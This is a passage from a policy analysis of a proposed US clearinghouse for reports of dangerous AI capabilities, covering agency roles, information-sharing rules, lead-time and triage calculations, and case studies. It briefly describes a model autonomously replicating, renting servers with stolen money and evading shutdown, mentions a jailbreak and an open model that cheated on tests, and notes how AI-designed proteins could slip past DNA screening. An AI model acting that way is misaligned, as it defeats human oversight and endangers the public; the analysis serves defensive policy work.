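The groups copy critical infrastructure protection, where each sector has an agency called its Sector Risk Management Agency and councils bring together the other agencies involved. This structure fits AI imperfectly because an AI model that can hack industrial controls threatens many sectors at once, and CISA would have to work through the agency responsible for each. O'Brien and colleagues recommend the arrangement but leave the infrastructure system's own difficulties for further research.

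### Capabilities that no agency owns

No organization is obviously responsible for handling autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new machines. A model that rented servers with stolen money and evaded attempts to shut it down might concern the FBI, the Treasury, CISA and several cloud companies, each of which would see only part of the problem.

O'Brien and colleagues would give such cases to a team in the clearinghouse until a more suitable owner is found. Homeland Security does similar work in infrastructure protection, watching for risks that affect multiple sectors. The two Treasury offices are presumably on the list because a model acting alone would need money.

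The weakest part of the scheme is that a 15-person office set up to sort reports would have to plan and coordinate the response to the risk that the rest of the government understands least. Its proposed budget has no separate line for that work. O'Brien and colleagues expect the developer to act first by containing the model or shutting it down. That works while the model is on the developer's own servers, but the office would be needed most after the model had left those servers.

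CAISI could be a better temporary owner. In *After Mythos*, a 2026 memo from the think tank that published the original proposal, Rosen and Covino recommend that the White House direct CAISI to test models for loss of control. CAISI would still need a partner that can investigate crimes and deal with cloud companies.

Persuasion has the opposite problem, because several agencies each cover part of it. The Federal Trade Commission handles consumer fraud and the Federal Election Commission handles campaign money, but neither is responsible for a model that is very good at changing voters' minds. A federal office that tried to defend against lawful political persuasion would also meet fierce and justified objections.

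### Two reports, step by step

O'Brien and colleagues test their design on two imaginary reports, one about hacking and one about biology.

| Stage | Cyber capability | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Finds and exploits flaws in critical infrastructure without human help | Designs viruses, and more of the designs look viable with each version |
| Finder | The developer, partway through training | Academic biosecurity researchers, before release |
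| Route | Straight to the clearinghouse | Through the developer if reporting is mandatory; otherwise the researchers may go directly |
| Recipient | CISA | HHS or the Defense Department |
| First response | CISA verifies the result and alerts the National Security Council; the developer tightens security | The lead agency tests the finding in a Defense Department laboratory and consults other agencies |
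| Longer response | Agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws for patching; policymakers impose security requirements on developers | Better DNA screening, limits on who can use the tool, vaccine research and continued monitoring |

The biological tool in the scenario could help someone design a virus that spreads more easily or has a longer incubation period. DNA synthesis companies screen orders mostly by comparing them with a database of known dangerous sequences. The tool could defeat this screening because it can design a protein that does the same harm but has a different sequence. Forecasts in the scenario suggest that many more groups could build something similar within 6 to 12 months.

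Agencies, researchers and synthesis companies therefore develop screening that doesn't rely only on similarity to known pathogens. The government could also push for the tool to attach a cryptographically signed certificate to every design, recording what the user asked for, so that a synthesis company could check it for harmful intent. This would work only if companies refused orders without a certificate, because an attacker could otherwise use a different tool or delete the certificate. But refusing those orders would also block scientists who design harmless sequences by hand, unless they had another way to get approval.

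### Where the scenarios assume too much

Both stories depend on someone with evidence choosing to report it or being legally required to. As of late 2026, no federal law required such reports. Rosen and Covino add that testing of companies' in-house models is voluntary and uneven, and that CAISI's agreements with developers appear to cover only models intended for release. The imaginary cyber model is still in training, so the government might have no agreement that lets it examine the model.

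CISA then verifies the result, using testing capacity that O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to fund. Rosen and Covino say that CAISI, which has most of the government's expertise on frontier models, lacks the legal authority and resources for its mission. They ask for at least $84 million a year for CAISI, whose budget the Associated Press reported as $10 million.

Using the model to find and patch flaws is probably the most valuable step, but it is expensive. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, proposes a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for such work, more than 60 times the clearinghouse's proposed annual budget. Even with the money, officials can't patch most infrastructure themselves, because private companies and local governments run much of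 it.

The security requirements for developers would also need a legal basis. In June 2026 President Trump directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to help protect advanced AI from theft, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) provides only for partnerships with "willing private-sector companies".

The biological scenario gives the lead to the Defense Department or HHS, but the list of working groups gives it to HHS alone, so it isn't clear who is in charge. With perhaps six months before other groups have the tool, the two departments shouldn't use any of that time to settle the question. The lead agency also only requests that the developer restrict access, and O'Brien and colleagues' summary describes the tool as open-source. If the developer refuses and publishes the new version, it will be too late to restrict access.

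### How widely to share a warning

Every additional recipient can help with the defence but could also leak the report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each organisation has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is about 16% if the clearinghouse sends the report to the biology lead and the 16 other bodies, and about 87% if it sends the report to 200 hospitals and companies.

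Giving most recipients instructions without the finding behind them should reduce this danger. A water utility needs to know which controller to update and by when, but not the test results, the name of the model or the prompts that produced the attack. O'Brien and colleagues similarly suggest that testers' personal details and the specifics of response plans could stay with the clearinghouse or the lead agency.

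Recipients may delay or ignore instructions that come without reasons. A utility with a hundred overdue updates may put the new one last, and a hospital may not buy an expensive drug just because an agency tells it to. Even when the reason is withheld, attackers can often find a software flaw by comparing the patched program with the old version. The lead agency therefore has to explain enough to persuade recipients to act, and should send instructions only when recipients can follow them quickly.

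O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the clearinghouse could send reports to a whole group through a mailing list or a more secure channel. For the most serious findings, it would be safer to send the group a short notice and give the full report only to members who explain why they need it.

### Four sets of handling rules

The clearinghouse could use existing confidentiality rules, of which classification is the strictest. O'Brien and colleagues mention several, from the strict rules protecting infrastructure information to the looser Traffic Light Protocol, but don't choose among them.

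| Rule | Who may receive the information | Main limit for capability reports |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol | Whoever the sender's colour label allows | Relies on recipients' good faith |
| Controlled unclassified information (CUI) | People with a lawful government purpose | The label alone doesn't block a freedom-of-information request |
| Protected critical infrastructure information (PCII) | Trained people who need it for infrastructure security | Covers only what companies submit voluntarily |
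| Classification | People with a clearance and a need to know | Most defenders can't read it |

Security teams around the world use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely information may be shared. Red limits it to the people in the exchange. Amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it, and a stricter version excludes clients. Green allows sharing within a professional community but not in public, and clear has no limit on sharing. The labels have no legal force by themselves, but a sender can apply one in seconds, and foreign companies can follow it as easily as American ones.

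Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is a federal category for sensitive information that isn't classified. Agencies must store and share it under common rules, and they can sign agreements that hold companies to similar rules. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) is a form of CUI with stronger protection. Officials can't release it under freedom-of-information laws, and regulators generally can't use it against the company that submitted it.

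Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) status would appeal to a developer worried about disclosure, but it covers only information that a company gives voluntarily, so a report required by law would probably not qualify. The information must also concern the security of infrastructure, and a finding about virus design may not. If Congress made reporting mandatory, it would need to write equivalent protection into the same law.

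Classification restricts sharing the most, though it applies to fewer reports than one might expect. The government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a company's test result isn't classified merely because it is alarming. Information about nuclear weapon design is the main exception. But if an agency adds intelligence about who wants the capability, the combined document may be classified, and the developer's staff may be unable to read the government's assessment of their model. Agencies could avoid some of these restrictions by putting the intelligence in a separate annex.

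### Companies without clearances

Governments cannot give security clearances to everyone who might need a warning. Hersman proposes a small core of cleared experts at AI companies, supplemented by "one-time read-ons", in which officials brief someone on a single secret without giving them continuing access. For example, officials could tell a developer's chief virologist about one hostile group without sharing other classified information.

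She also wants agencies to use tear lines, which separate a report's classified details from a version below the line that recipients without a full clearance can use. In a report for a power company, the part above the line might name the foreign agency planning an attack and explain how American spies found out, while the part below would list the equipment at risk and the settings to change.

Hersman also suggests lowering a document's classification automatically after a set time. This could put pressure on a slow agency, much as the 45-day deadline does on a slow software vendor, as long as senior officials had to justify each extension in writing.

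### Competing developers

When one company reports a dangerous capability, the clearinghouse could ask that company's rivals to run the same test without saying whose result prompted the request. Hersman suggests that companies send anonymised data to a central body instead of to each other, which would also reduce the antitrust risk. But with only 5 to 10 companies at the frontier, a rival could often guess the source, especially if one company had just delayed a release.

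A developer asked to test for a certain ability can infer that somebody's model probably has it. This hardly matters for a weapons capability, because few companies want to sell one. But learning of a jump in hacking or autonomous research might encourage a rival to speed up.

An industry body could pass on some of these reports. The Frontier Model Forum could be a contact point between its members and the national security agencies, according to *Beyond Corporate Promises*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But developers outside the forum might not receive them.

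In 2024, a group of senators suggested considering a broader body, an Information Sharing and Analysis Center for AI. Many industries already have such centres, usually private, for exchanging security warnings. O'Brien and colleagues preferred a government office because of the secrets involved. They also feared that a centre responsible for every kind of AI risk would receive too many reports to analyse the dangerous ones quickly.

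### Foreign governments

A model that can attack American power stations can probably attack British ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest telling the Five Eyes partners, individual countries or the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, about such capabilities. They leave open how differences in intellectual property and privacy law would affect this sharing.

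The White House memorandum orders the State Department to develop a strategy for sharing intelligence findings with allies, but the findings concern foreign AI that threatens the United States. An ally might therefore hear about a dangerous Chinese model sooner than about a dangerous American one that its own hospitals use.

Allies may also be unable to check what they hear. Hersman expects most other countries to fall further behind the United States and Britain in knowledge, because few foreigners have access to the most advanced models. A government that can't test a model has to take the American assessment on trust, and may suspect a commercial motive if the warning concerns a competitor's product. A test that the ally can run on models it does have would be more persuasive than a conclusion alone.

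### What agencies could tell developers

Agencies can also usefully share information with AI developers. The CNAS study found that AI companies lack national security expertise, so their staff may not recognise the early stages of a weapons programme in a user's questions. If an agency told a developer how a particular group was trying to disguise its work, the developer could look for the same pattern and train its classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers) to catch it.

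The June memorandum gave agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with companies, which may include threat intelligence, joint testing and help with vetting staff. The partnerships are meant to protect the models from theft, including "distillation", in which someone trains a cheaper copy on a model's answers. Warning a developer about who wants its weights is useful, but it doesn't tell the developer who is using its chatbot to plan an attack. Hersman also criticises the partnerships as ad hoc and focused on cyber threats.

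Rosen and Covino propose a more permanent arrangement in which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would combine classified intelligence with what CAISI learns from industry, then warn federal agencies and companies through suitably classified channels. The office would also track agreed signs that foreign models were approaching dangerous capabilities. Each sign would have a response decided in advance, such as tighter export controls, so a warning would be harder to ignore.

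A developer that discovers a terrorist among its customers will naturally want to close the account, but that would alert the terrorist, and the intelligence agency may prefer to keep watching. The developer and the agency need to agree in advance who decides, and the developer shouldn't have to keep supplying dangerous answers while an investigation continues.

Political disputes could also interrupt the flow of warnings. Under the memorandum, agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the administration's AI policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, including for threat intelligence sharing. Such a company could therefore depend on a temporary exception to receive warnings about attacks on its own models.

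### Choosing who gets a model early

Some defenders need early access to a new model as well as a warning. Using the model before the public does, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, lets them search their own systems for flaws that attackers could later use it to find. Someone has to decide which defenders get this access.

Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, object to developers deciding alone who gets early access. No developer knows all the technology that hospitals, power companies and telephone networks depend on, so whole sectors could be left out. A company with early access can also advertise better security than its competitors. Those left out can only guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or connections. Comcast runs a large network and presumably wants access itself, but its rivals could make the same complaint.

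Bringing in officials doesn't remove the problem of favouritism, because an administration has political favourites just as a developer has commercial ones. The June 2026 order lets developers choose partners together with the government, and critics already fear that the government will reward friends and punish opponents.

The Aspen Digital proposal would publish the rules but keep the technical details secret. A public framework would explain who is eligible, how to apply, what participants must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and what happens to anyone who misuses the model. Eligibility would depend on how much harm an organisation's failure would cause, or on whether its technology made it unusually well placed to find important flaws. The proposal suggests that existing advisory bodies and infrastructure councils could run the process without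 a licensing system.

Those criteria would still admit far more organisations than a developer could safely supply at once, so the developer must decide who gets access first. If 500 water utilities all use control software from the same four suppliers, giving the model to those suppliers could produce fixes for all 500, whereas giving it to the 20 largest utilities would mainly protect those 20 and leave more people holding a dangerous tool. Suppliers and the maintainers of widely used free software should usually come first, even though they are less prominent than the big banks and utilities. Volunteer maintainers would also need money and help to use the access.

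Published rules make favouritism easier to prove, though they can't prevent it. A rejected applicant could point to the criterion it met and ask for written reasons. The coordinator could reasonably withhold participants' names, because a list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking model would help a thief choose a target. It could instead publish the number of participants in each sector, which would be enough to show if, for example, it had given 30 places to banks and none to hospitals.

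Secrecy creates a more serious problem when the government wants to use the capability. The NSA defends American networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so its officials may see a model's new method of attack as an opportunity and prefer that nobody patch the flaws it exploits. Governments already face this choice with individual software flaws, and the United States and others have created "vulnerability equities" processes to weigh the intelligence value of keeping a flaw secret against the public's interest in having it fixed.

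A capability clearinghouse would need a similar process, with a vote for the agencies that protect hospitals and utilities and a time limit on any decision to stay silent. Silence should also be harder to justify for a capability than for a single flaw. The government may be the only one that knows about a flaw in a foreign system, but it can't expect to remain the only one with a capability that other developers could reproduce within months.

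## How much time a warning gives defenders

Other developers can usually reproduce a dangerous capability sooner or later, so a warning about one is useful only for a limited time. Lead time measures that period:

lead time = date hostile actors gain access − date defenders learn of the capability

Lead time is the time between a warning and attackers getting the capability. A warning arrives in time if its lead time is longer than the response time, which is how long defenders need to check the report, choose a remedy, build it and install it. Suppose an agency warns water utilities on 1 March and a criminal gang gets the capability on 1 July, which gives a lead time of 122 days. Utilities that need 90 days to respond will be ready a month early, while those that need 200 will be exposed for 78 days. Lead time is negative if thieves copy a model before anyone reports what it can do.

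Different attackers gain access to a dangerous capability at different times. An intelligence service might steal the model's weights in the first week, a gang might wait until someone publishes a similar model, and a person working alone might need one that runs on a home computer. A clearinghouse should estimate a lead time for each, because an estimate of six months could be about right for the gang but much too long for the intelligence service.

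### What shortens the lead time

If someone steals the weights, defenders immediately lose their lead time against the thief, perhaps long before the developer notices. If the weights are published, defenders lose it against everyone with the hardware to run them. A public demonstration shows other developers that the capability is possible and roughly where to look, though it doesn't give anyone the model. Rivals may also reach the same capability independently, whatever the first developer does.

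A rival can match a restricted model's abilities within weeks. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, lists it as available to OpenAI's customers from 23 April. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Mythos Preview a score of 165 on Epoch's index of cyber ability and GPT-5.5 a score of 162. An attacker would still have had to get past OpenAI's safeguards, but restricting Mythos Preview no longer kept that level of ability out of reach.

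Keeping a finding secret helps only while other people can't reproduce it, and such secrets leak quickly. In late 2026 an internal research version of Claude found new ways for a quantum computer to attack lattice-based encryption, which cryptographers designed to withstand such computers. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Anthropic said it had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government before publishing on 30 November. But researchers had already heard about the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, a more widely used method.

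The attack was impractical, since it would need a computer with more atoms than the observable universe. If it had been practical, attackers would have had two weeks to study the kind of encryption it targeted, while most defenders had only rumours, some of them about the wrong kind. A clearinghouse that hears such rumours about a real danger should probably issue its warning earlier than planned, because by then secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed.

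Developers can also give defenders more time by delaying a release. Z.ai, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An American clearinghouse could not have required this delay, but it could have used the extra time.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Access through open-weight models, which anyone can download, is the easiest kind to measure. Developers keep the weights of closed models on their own servers. If open models reach a given level of ability some months after closed ones, that lag is a rough estimate of how long a new capability stays out of general reach.

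*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a complete attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older.

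AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It has fewer tests on simulated networks, so it considers the network result weaker evidence. Those networks also have no staff to notice and fight an attack, so the tests don't show that either kind of model could do as well against a well-defended company.

Several other groups have estimated the lag. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch's cyber index. Lyptus Research compared models on 291 hacking tasks by how long each would take a human expert, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. For general ability, Epoch AI used its broader index and Mozilla used the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's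 open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest estimate, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), uses another general index.

| Estimate | Ability | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
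| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | General | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

Raschka's two figures, 64 days and 93 days, are for the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developer published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after a closed model first reached the same score. By 3 December, the closed model's score was 93 days old. The 64-day figure is the relevant one for lead time because it measures how long that level of ability stayed out of public reach. Lee and Barry's figure of six to seven months counts back from October, so it overstates the wait for GLM-5.3, the open model they ranked highest, by however long its weights had already been public.

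The lag seems to be longer for hacking than for general ability, so a clearinghouse that relied on a general index might tell utilities they had less time than they did. But some evidence suggests a narrower gap in hacking. In tests by the firm Vals on simulated company networks, a DeepSeek open model completed 73% of tasks and OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81%, according to the Russian-language report The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. That eight-percentage-point difference can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on those tests rise.

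Other results are more reassuring. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open model for hacking at its release. GLM-5.3 completed three of the security firm Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, which was still Irregular's best result for an open model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In a separate test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model used code it remembered in about 80% of the successful runs that reviewers examined, so it may be worse at attacking unfamiliar software. Closed models did this too, so it's hard to say whether memorisation makes open models' lag look longer or shorter.

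Published weights are also not much use to someone who can't run them. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3, a large open model, lists at least 64 specialised AI chips. A gang could rent that hardware, but a person with one home computer would have to wait for a smaller model. *Open-weight models* reports Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less. Once attackers can run an open model, they may be able to afford many more attempts. At advertised prices, AISI put one long run on its simulated networks at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

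Past lags don't reliably predict how long the next capability will take to spread. AISI warned that its estimate did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In mid-October, six months later, the best open model scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, close to GPT-5.5's 162 and further below Mythos Preview's 165. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. AISI also says its results don't apply to other capabilities, so the estimate of four to seven months doesn't cover help with biological weapons.

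### From a lag to a lead time

The lag begins when a closed model becomes public, but a clearinghouse might learn of a capability earlier. Suppose a developer finds it f months before releasing the model and takes d months to report it, and the clearinghouse warns defenders the same day. If open models catch up g months after the release, then:

lead time = g + f − d

If the lag is four months and the developer finds the capability two months before release and reports it two weeks later, defenders have five and a half months. If the developer waits until the day of release to report it, defenders have four months. The formula assumes that nobody steals the weights or bypasses the safeguards before an open model arrives, so it gives the longest lead time defenders can expect for a given lag.

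Reporting delay matters more as the lag shrinks. Under the quarterly rule that BIS proposed in 2024, a developer could in some cases have taken 120 days to report a finding. That would have used up about 40% of the lag when open models were ten months behind, but it would use up almost all of a four-month lag. A 15-day deadline like the one California sets for safety incidents would use up about an eighth of a four-month lag.

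### How long defenders take

Response times are harder to estimate because one capability can make thousands of separate repairs necessary. The best recent evidence comes from Project Glasswing, whose members had used Mythos Preview since April. Only about 4% of the real flaws on the project's public list had fixes by early November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's figures.

This doesn't mean that a typical fix takes years, because researchers found some of the flaws late in that period and maintainers presumably dealt with the most dangerous ones first. But it suggests that a lead time of four to seven months isn't enough to fix everything a model like Mythos Preview can find, so a warning should help defenders choose which flaws to fix first.

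CERT/CC usually gives vendors 45 days to patch a vulnerability before publishing it. That fits easily within a four-month lead time, but users are still exposed until they install the patch. Open-source projects often make the problem worse by publishing the corrected code before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases before users had the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000 to develop and needed only one click from the victim.

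Once a fix is public, defenders can therefore face a second, much shorter deadline. For serious flaws, projects could keep the corrected code private until the update is ready to install. That's harder for volunteer projects that work entirely in public, and it doesn't protect users who put off updating.

Responses can also take longer when many serious flaws appear at once. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical disclosures in October 2026 that people called "Black October", after which the Wall Street Journal reported that cyber responders were strained. Lambert takes this as a sign that the system is working, because more people are now patching software. He may be right, but a utility that needs their help would still have to allow more time for a fix than it did in September.

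### One warning in time and one too late

The numbers in these two examples are invented. On 1 February 2027 a developer tells a clearinghouse that its unreleased model can take over a common type of water-plant controller. The developer releases the model with safeguards on 1 April, and an open model with the same ability appears on 1 August. The lead time, from the warning to the open model, is 181 days.

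CAISI takes 14 days to confirm the result, the four companies that make the controllers need 60 days to write and test updates, and utilities need 75 days to install them. The whole response takes 149 days and ends on 30 June, a month before attackers can download the open model. If the developer had waited 45 days to report, the same response would have ended on 14 August, almost two weeks too late. The utilities could recover that time by ordering replacement parts and scheduling shutdowns while the suppliers were still writing the updates.

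In the second example, researchers report on 1 February that a biological design tool can produce toxins that DNA synthesis companies' screening misses. The tool's developer plans to publish the next version on 1 April. The companies need three months to develop a new screening method, two to check that it doesn't block too many harmless orders, and four to install it everywhere. They finish on 1 November, seven months after the new version becomes available for anyone to download.

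The warning still has some value. Companies could have staff check the most suspicious orders by hand while they develop the new method, and those that handle the most orders could install it first. But the best use of the two months would be to persuade the developer to wait. If it agreed, the lead time would depend on when another group built a similar tool, which takes 6 to 12 months in O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical biological scenario. If the other group took 12 months from the date of the report, the companies would have three months to spare, but if it took six, they would be three months short.

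### Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and the June suspension

The events around Anthropic's Mythos models show how a warning can arrive early and still reach many defenders in a form they can't use.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic widens access to about 200 organisations; President Trump signs his order on frontier models |
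| 9 June | Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, becomes available to the public |
| 12 June | A government directive leads Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The government lifts its controls and Anthropic restores access |
| 16 October | Epoch's best open model still scores below Mythos Preview on hacking |

Anthropic knew about the hacking ability before April, when its partners learned of it. Everyone else learned of it from the public announcement, at least six months before any open model in Epoch's index matched it. By AISI's measure that is a long lead time. But a hospital outside the first group could not use the model to search its own systems, and Mondaq reports that access widened only in June. The order signed that day gave CISA 30 days to issue guidance that would, among other things, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity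 tools, including the most capable models where appropriate.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the June suspension was justified. Anthropic said the jailbreak that prompted it exposed nothing that other public models couldn't find, while officials gave no details of their concern. Hersman, who wants the two sides to work together more closely, says the government's conduct seems "punitive and arbitrary", but neither side has published enough evidence to show whether the suspension was justified.

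Any customer using the two models for defence lost access to them for the 18 days of the suspension, which is between 8% and 15% of a lead time of four to seven months. That loss may have been justified if the jailbreak was as dangerous as officials evidently feared, but if Anthropic was right, defenders lost the time without any benefit.

A clearinghouse would already have had a report on Mythos Preview's abilities from April. When the jailbreak arrived in June, its staff could have asked CAISI to run the same demonstration on Fable 5 and on other companies' public models to test Anthropic's main claim. The tests should take days, and officials could have restricted only the disputed function in the meantime. This would not have helped if the government was acting on intelligence that the clearinghouse's staff weren't cleared to see, or if officials had not consulted the clearinghouse before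 sending the directive.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave notice of its GPT-6 Astra model's cyber capability in August and September 2026. When the company submitted Astra for federal review under the voluntary framework, Sam Altman told Axios that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models improved. The White House didn't respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News, so only the company's account of the review is public.

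The most important date for measuring lead time is when officials first had the model, and that date is missing. A power company knows when OpenAI spoke publicly, but not whether officials had already spent a month studying an attack that would work on its equipment.

The power company can still roughly estimate how much time it has left. If open models trail by four to seven months, one as good at hacking as Astra should appear between January and April 2027. OpenAI could not have extended that period much by holding Astra back, because by late October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had matched its score of 171 on Epoch's cyber index. The best open model was 11 points behind.

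A clearinghouse could have recorded when officials first received Astra. After OpenAI's August notice, it could also have sent infrastructure companies an estimated date and a list of equipment to fix. Starting in August instead of September would have given the companies about another month, which could be enough for one that can install updates remotely to finish in time. A plant that can update its controllers only during a yearly shutdown in May would be too late for the January-to-April period either way, and would need advice on isolating those controllers until the shutdown.

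## Why more reports can produce fewer warnings

A clearinghouse that receives more reports may warn defenders about fewer dangers, or warn them later, even though it should learn of more. People call this overload, but they use the word for three different problems. The staff may have more reports than they can read. They may have time to read everything but find so few serious reports that they stop taking alarms seriously. Or the reports may leave out information the staff need to judge them. Hiring more analysts shortens a backlog but helps much less with false alarms or missing information.

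### False alarms when serious reports are rare

Suppose a clearinghouse receives 1,000 reports in a year, 10 of them serious. Its staff triage well, flagging 90% of the serious reports and wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. They catch nine serious reports and miss one, but they also flag 99 of the 990 others. Only nine of the 108 flagged reports are serious, a precision of about 8%.

Most people expect a much higher figure from staff who are right nine times out of ten because they forget how rare serious reports are, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. *Intrusion Detection*, a University of Texas at Austin lecture on software that monitors networks for break-ins, uses the same percentages and finds that about 92% of alarms are false.

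If b is the share of reports that are serious, d the share of those that staff catch, and f the share of other reports that they wrongly flag, then:

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

| Serious reports in 1,000 | Share caught | Others wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10 | 90% | 1% | 9 | About 10 | 48% |
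| 100 | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.9 on average | About 100 | 1% |

Catching every serious report hardly improves precision, while cutting the share of harmless reports wrongly flagged from 10% to 1% raises precision to almost half. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) found the same for a small computer network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them left by intruders. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only one in 100,000 harmless entries.

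A clearinghouse can also raise the base rate by discouraging irrelevant reports. O'Brien and colleagues suggest telling the public clearly that the system is for a small set of issues, not AI problems in general. If that kept out 900 harmless reports and no serious ones, the same triage would produce nine true alarms and nine false ones.

Analysts can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence before they flag a report, but they then miss more of the serious reports. *Are Bankers "Crying Wolf"?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022), a study of Italian banks, represents this trade-off with two overlapping bell curves, one for the evidence about guilty customers and one for the evidence about innocent ones. Wherever a bank sets its threshold, some guilty customers fall below it and some innocent ones above. The next table applies the same idea to the 1,000 reports, using curves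 of equal width placed so that the middle threshold gives the original 90% and 10%.

| Threshold | Serious reports caught, of 10 | Serious reports missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.9 | 4.1 | 10 | 37% |
| Middle | 9.0 | 1.0 | 99 | 8% |
| Loose | 9.9 | 0.1 | 402 | 2% |

Better evidence, such as a second check, would move the curves apart and reduce both kinds of error. If another team reviewed the 108 flagged reports with the same accuracy, it would keep about eight of the nine serious reports and 10 of the 99 false alarms, which would raise precision to 45%. But the second team has to use a different test, because repeating a flawed test mostly repeats its mistakes.

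*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for network alarms, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. But a clearinghouse that waits for more evidence leaves defenders less time to respond.

Low precision does the most damage after a report leaves the office. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, paper mills and ships which suggest that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also mentions old burglars' advice that the best time to tackle an alarm system is during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. He had no experiments on computer security staff, and nobody has tested officials who receive AI warnings. But a hospital will probably be slow to act on a warning if it has already prepared for 11 false ones.

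### How a backlog grows

In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one analyst handles reports in the order they arrive. Reports arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average. The mean time between a report's arrival and its completion is then:

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of reports the analyst could finish in a year if another were always waiting. A queue forms even when the analyst has time to spare overall, because the analyst can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one.

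Suppose again that 10 of the proposed office's 15 staff each spend 1,800 hours a year on triage, and that a report takes an average of 14.4 hours of work, so each analyst can finish 125 reports a year. If 1,000 reports arrive, the top of the expected range, each analyst gets 100 and works at 80% of capacity. A report then takes 1/(125 − 100) of a year, or about 15 days, to get through triage, including the time it spends waiting. If 1,188 arrive, the analysts work at 95% of capacity and a report takes about 58 days. A 19% increase in reports therefore quadruples the delay, which takes up almost half of a four-month lead time.

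Above 100% of capacity, the backlog simply keeps growing. With 1,500 reports a year, the office would fall behind by another 250 every year.

These delays apply if each analyst has a separate queue. If any of the ten could take any report, the average delay would be only about three and a half days at 80% of capacity and eight days at 95%. However, few people can judge both a hacking tool and a virus design. The office could still shorten waits somewhat by letting any analyst do the first reading and leaving the full assessment to specialists. But reports probably won't arrive at random. Several developers may release models in the same month, which would make waits longer than the formula predicts.

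Sorting by priority gets the most urgent reports handled much sooner but slightly delays the rest. Suppose the analysts have separate queues, work at 95% of capacity and always take an urgent report next. If a tenth of reports are urgent, those take about six days instead of 58, while the others take about 64. The average is still 58 days because sorting doesn't add working hours.
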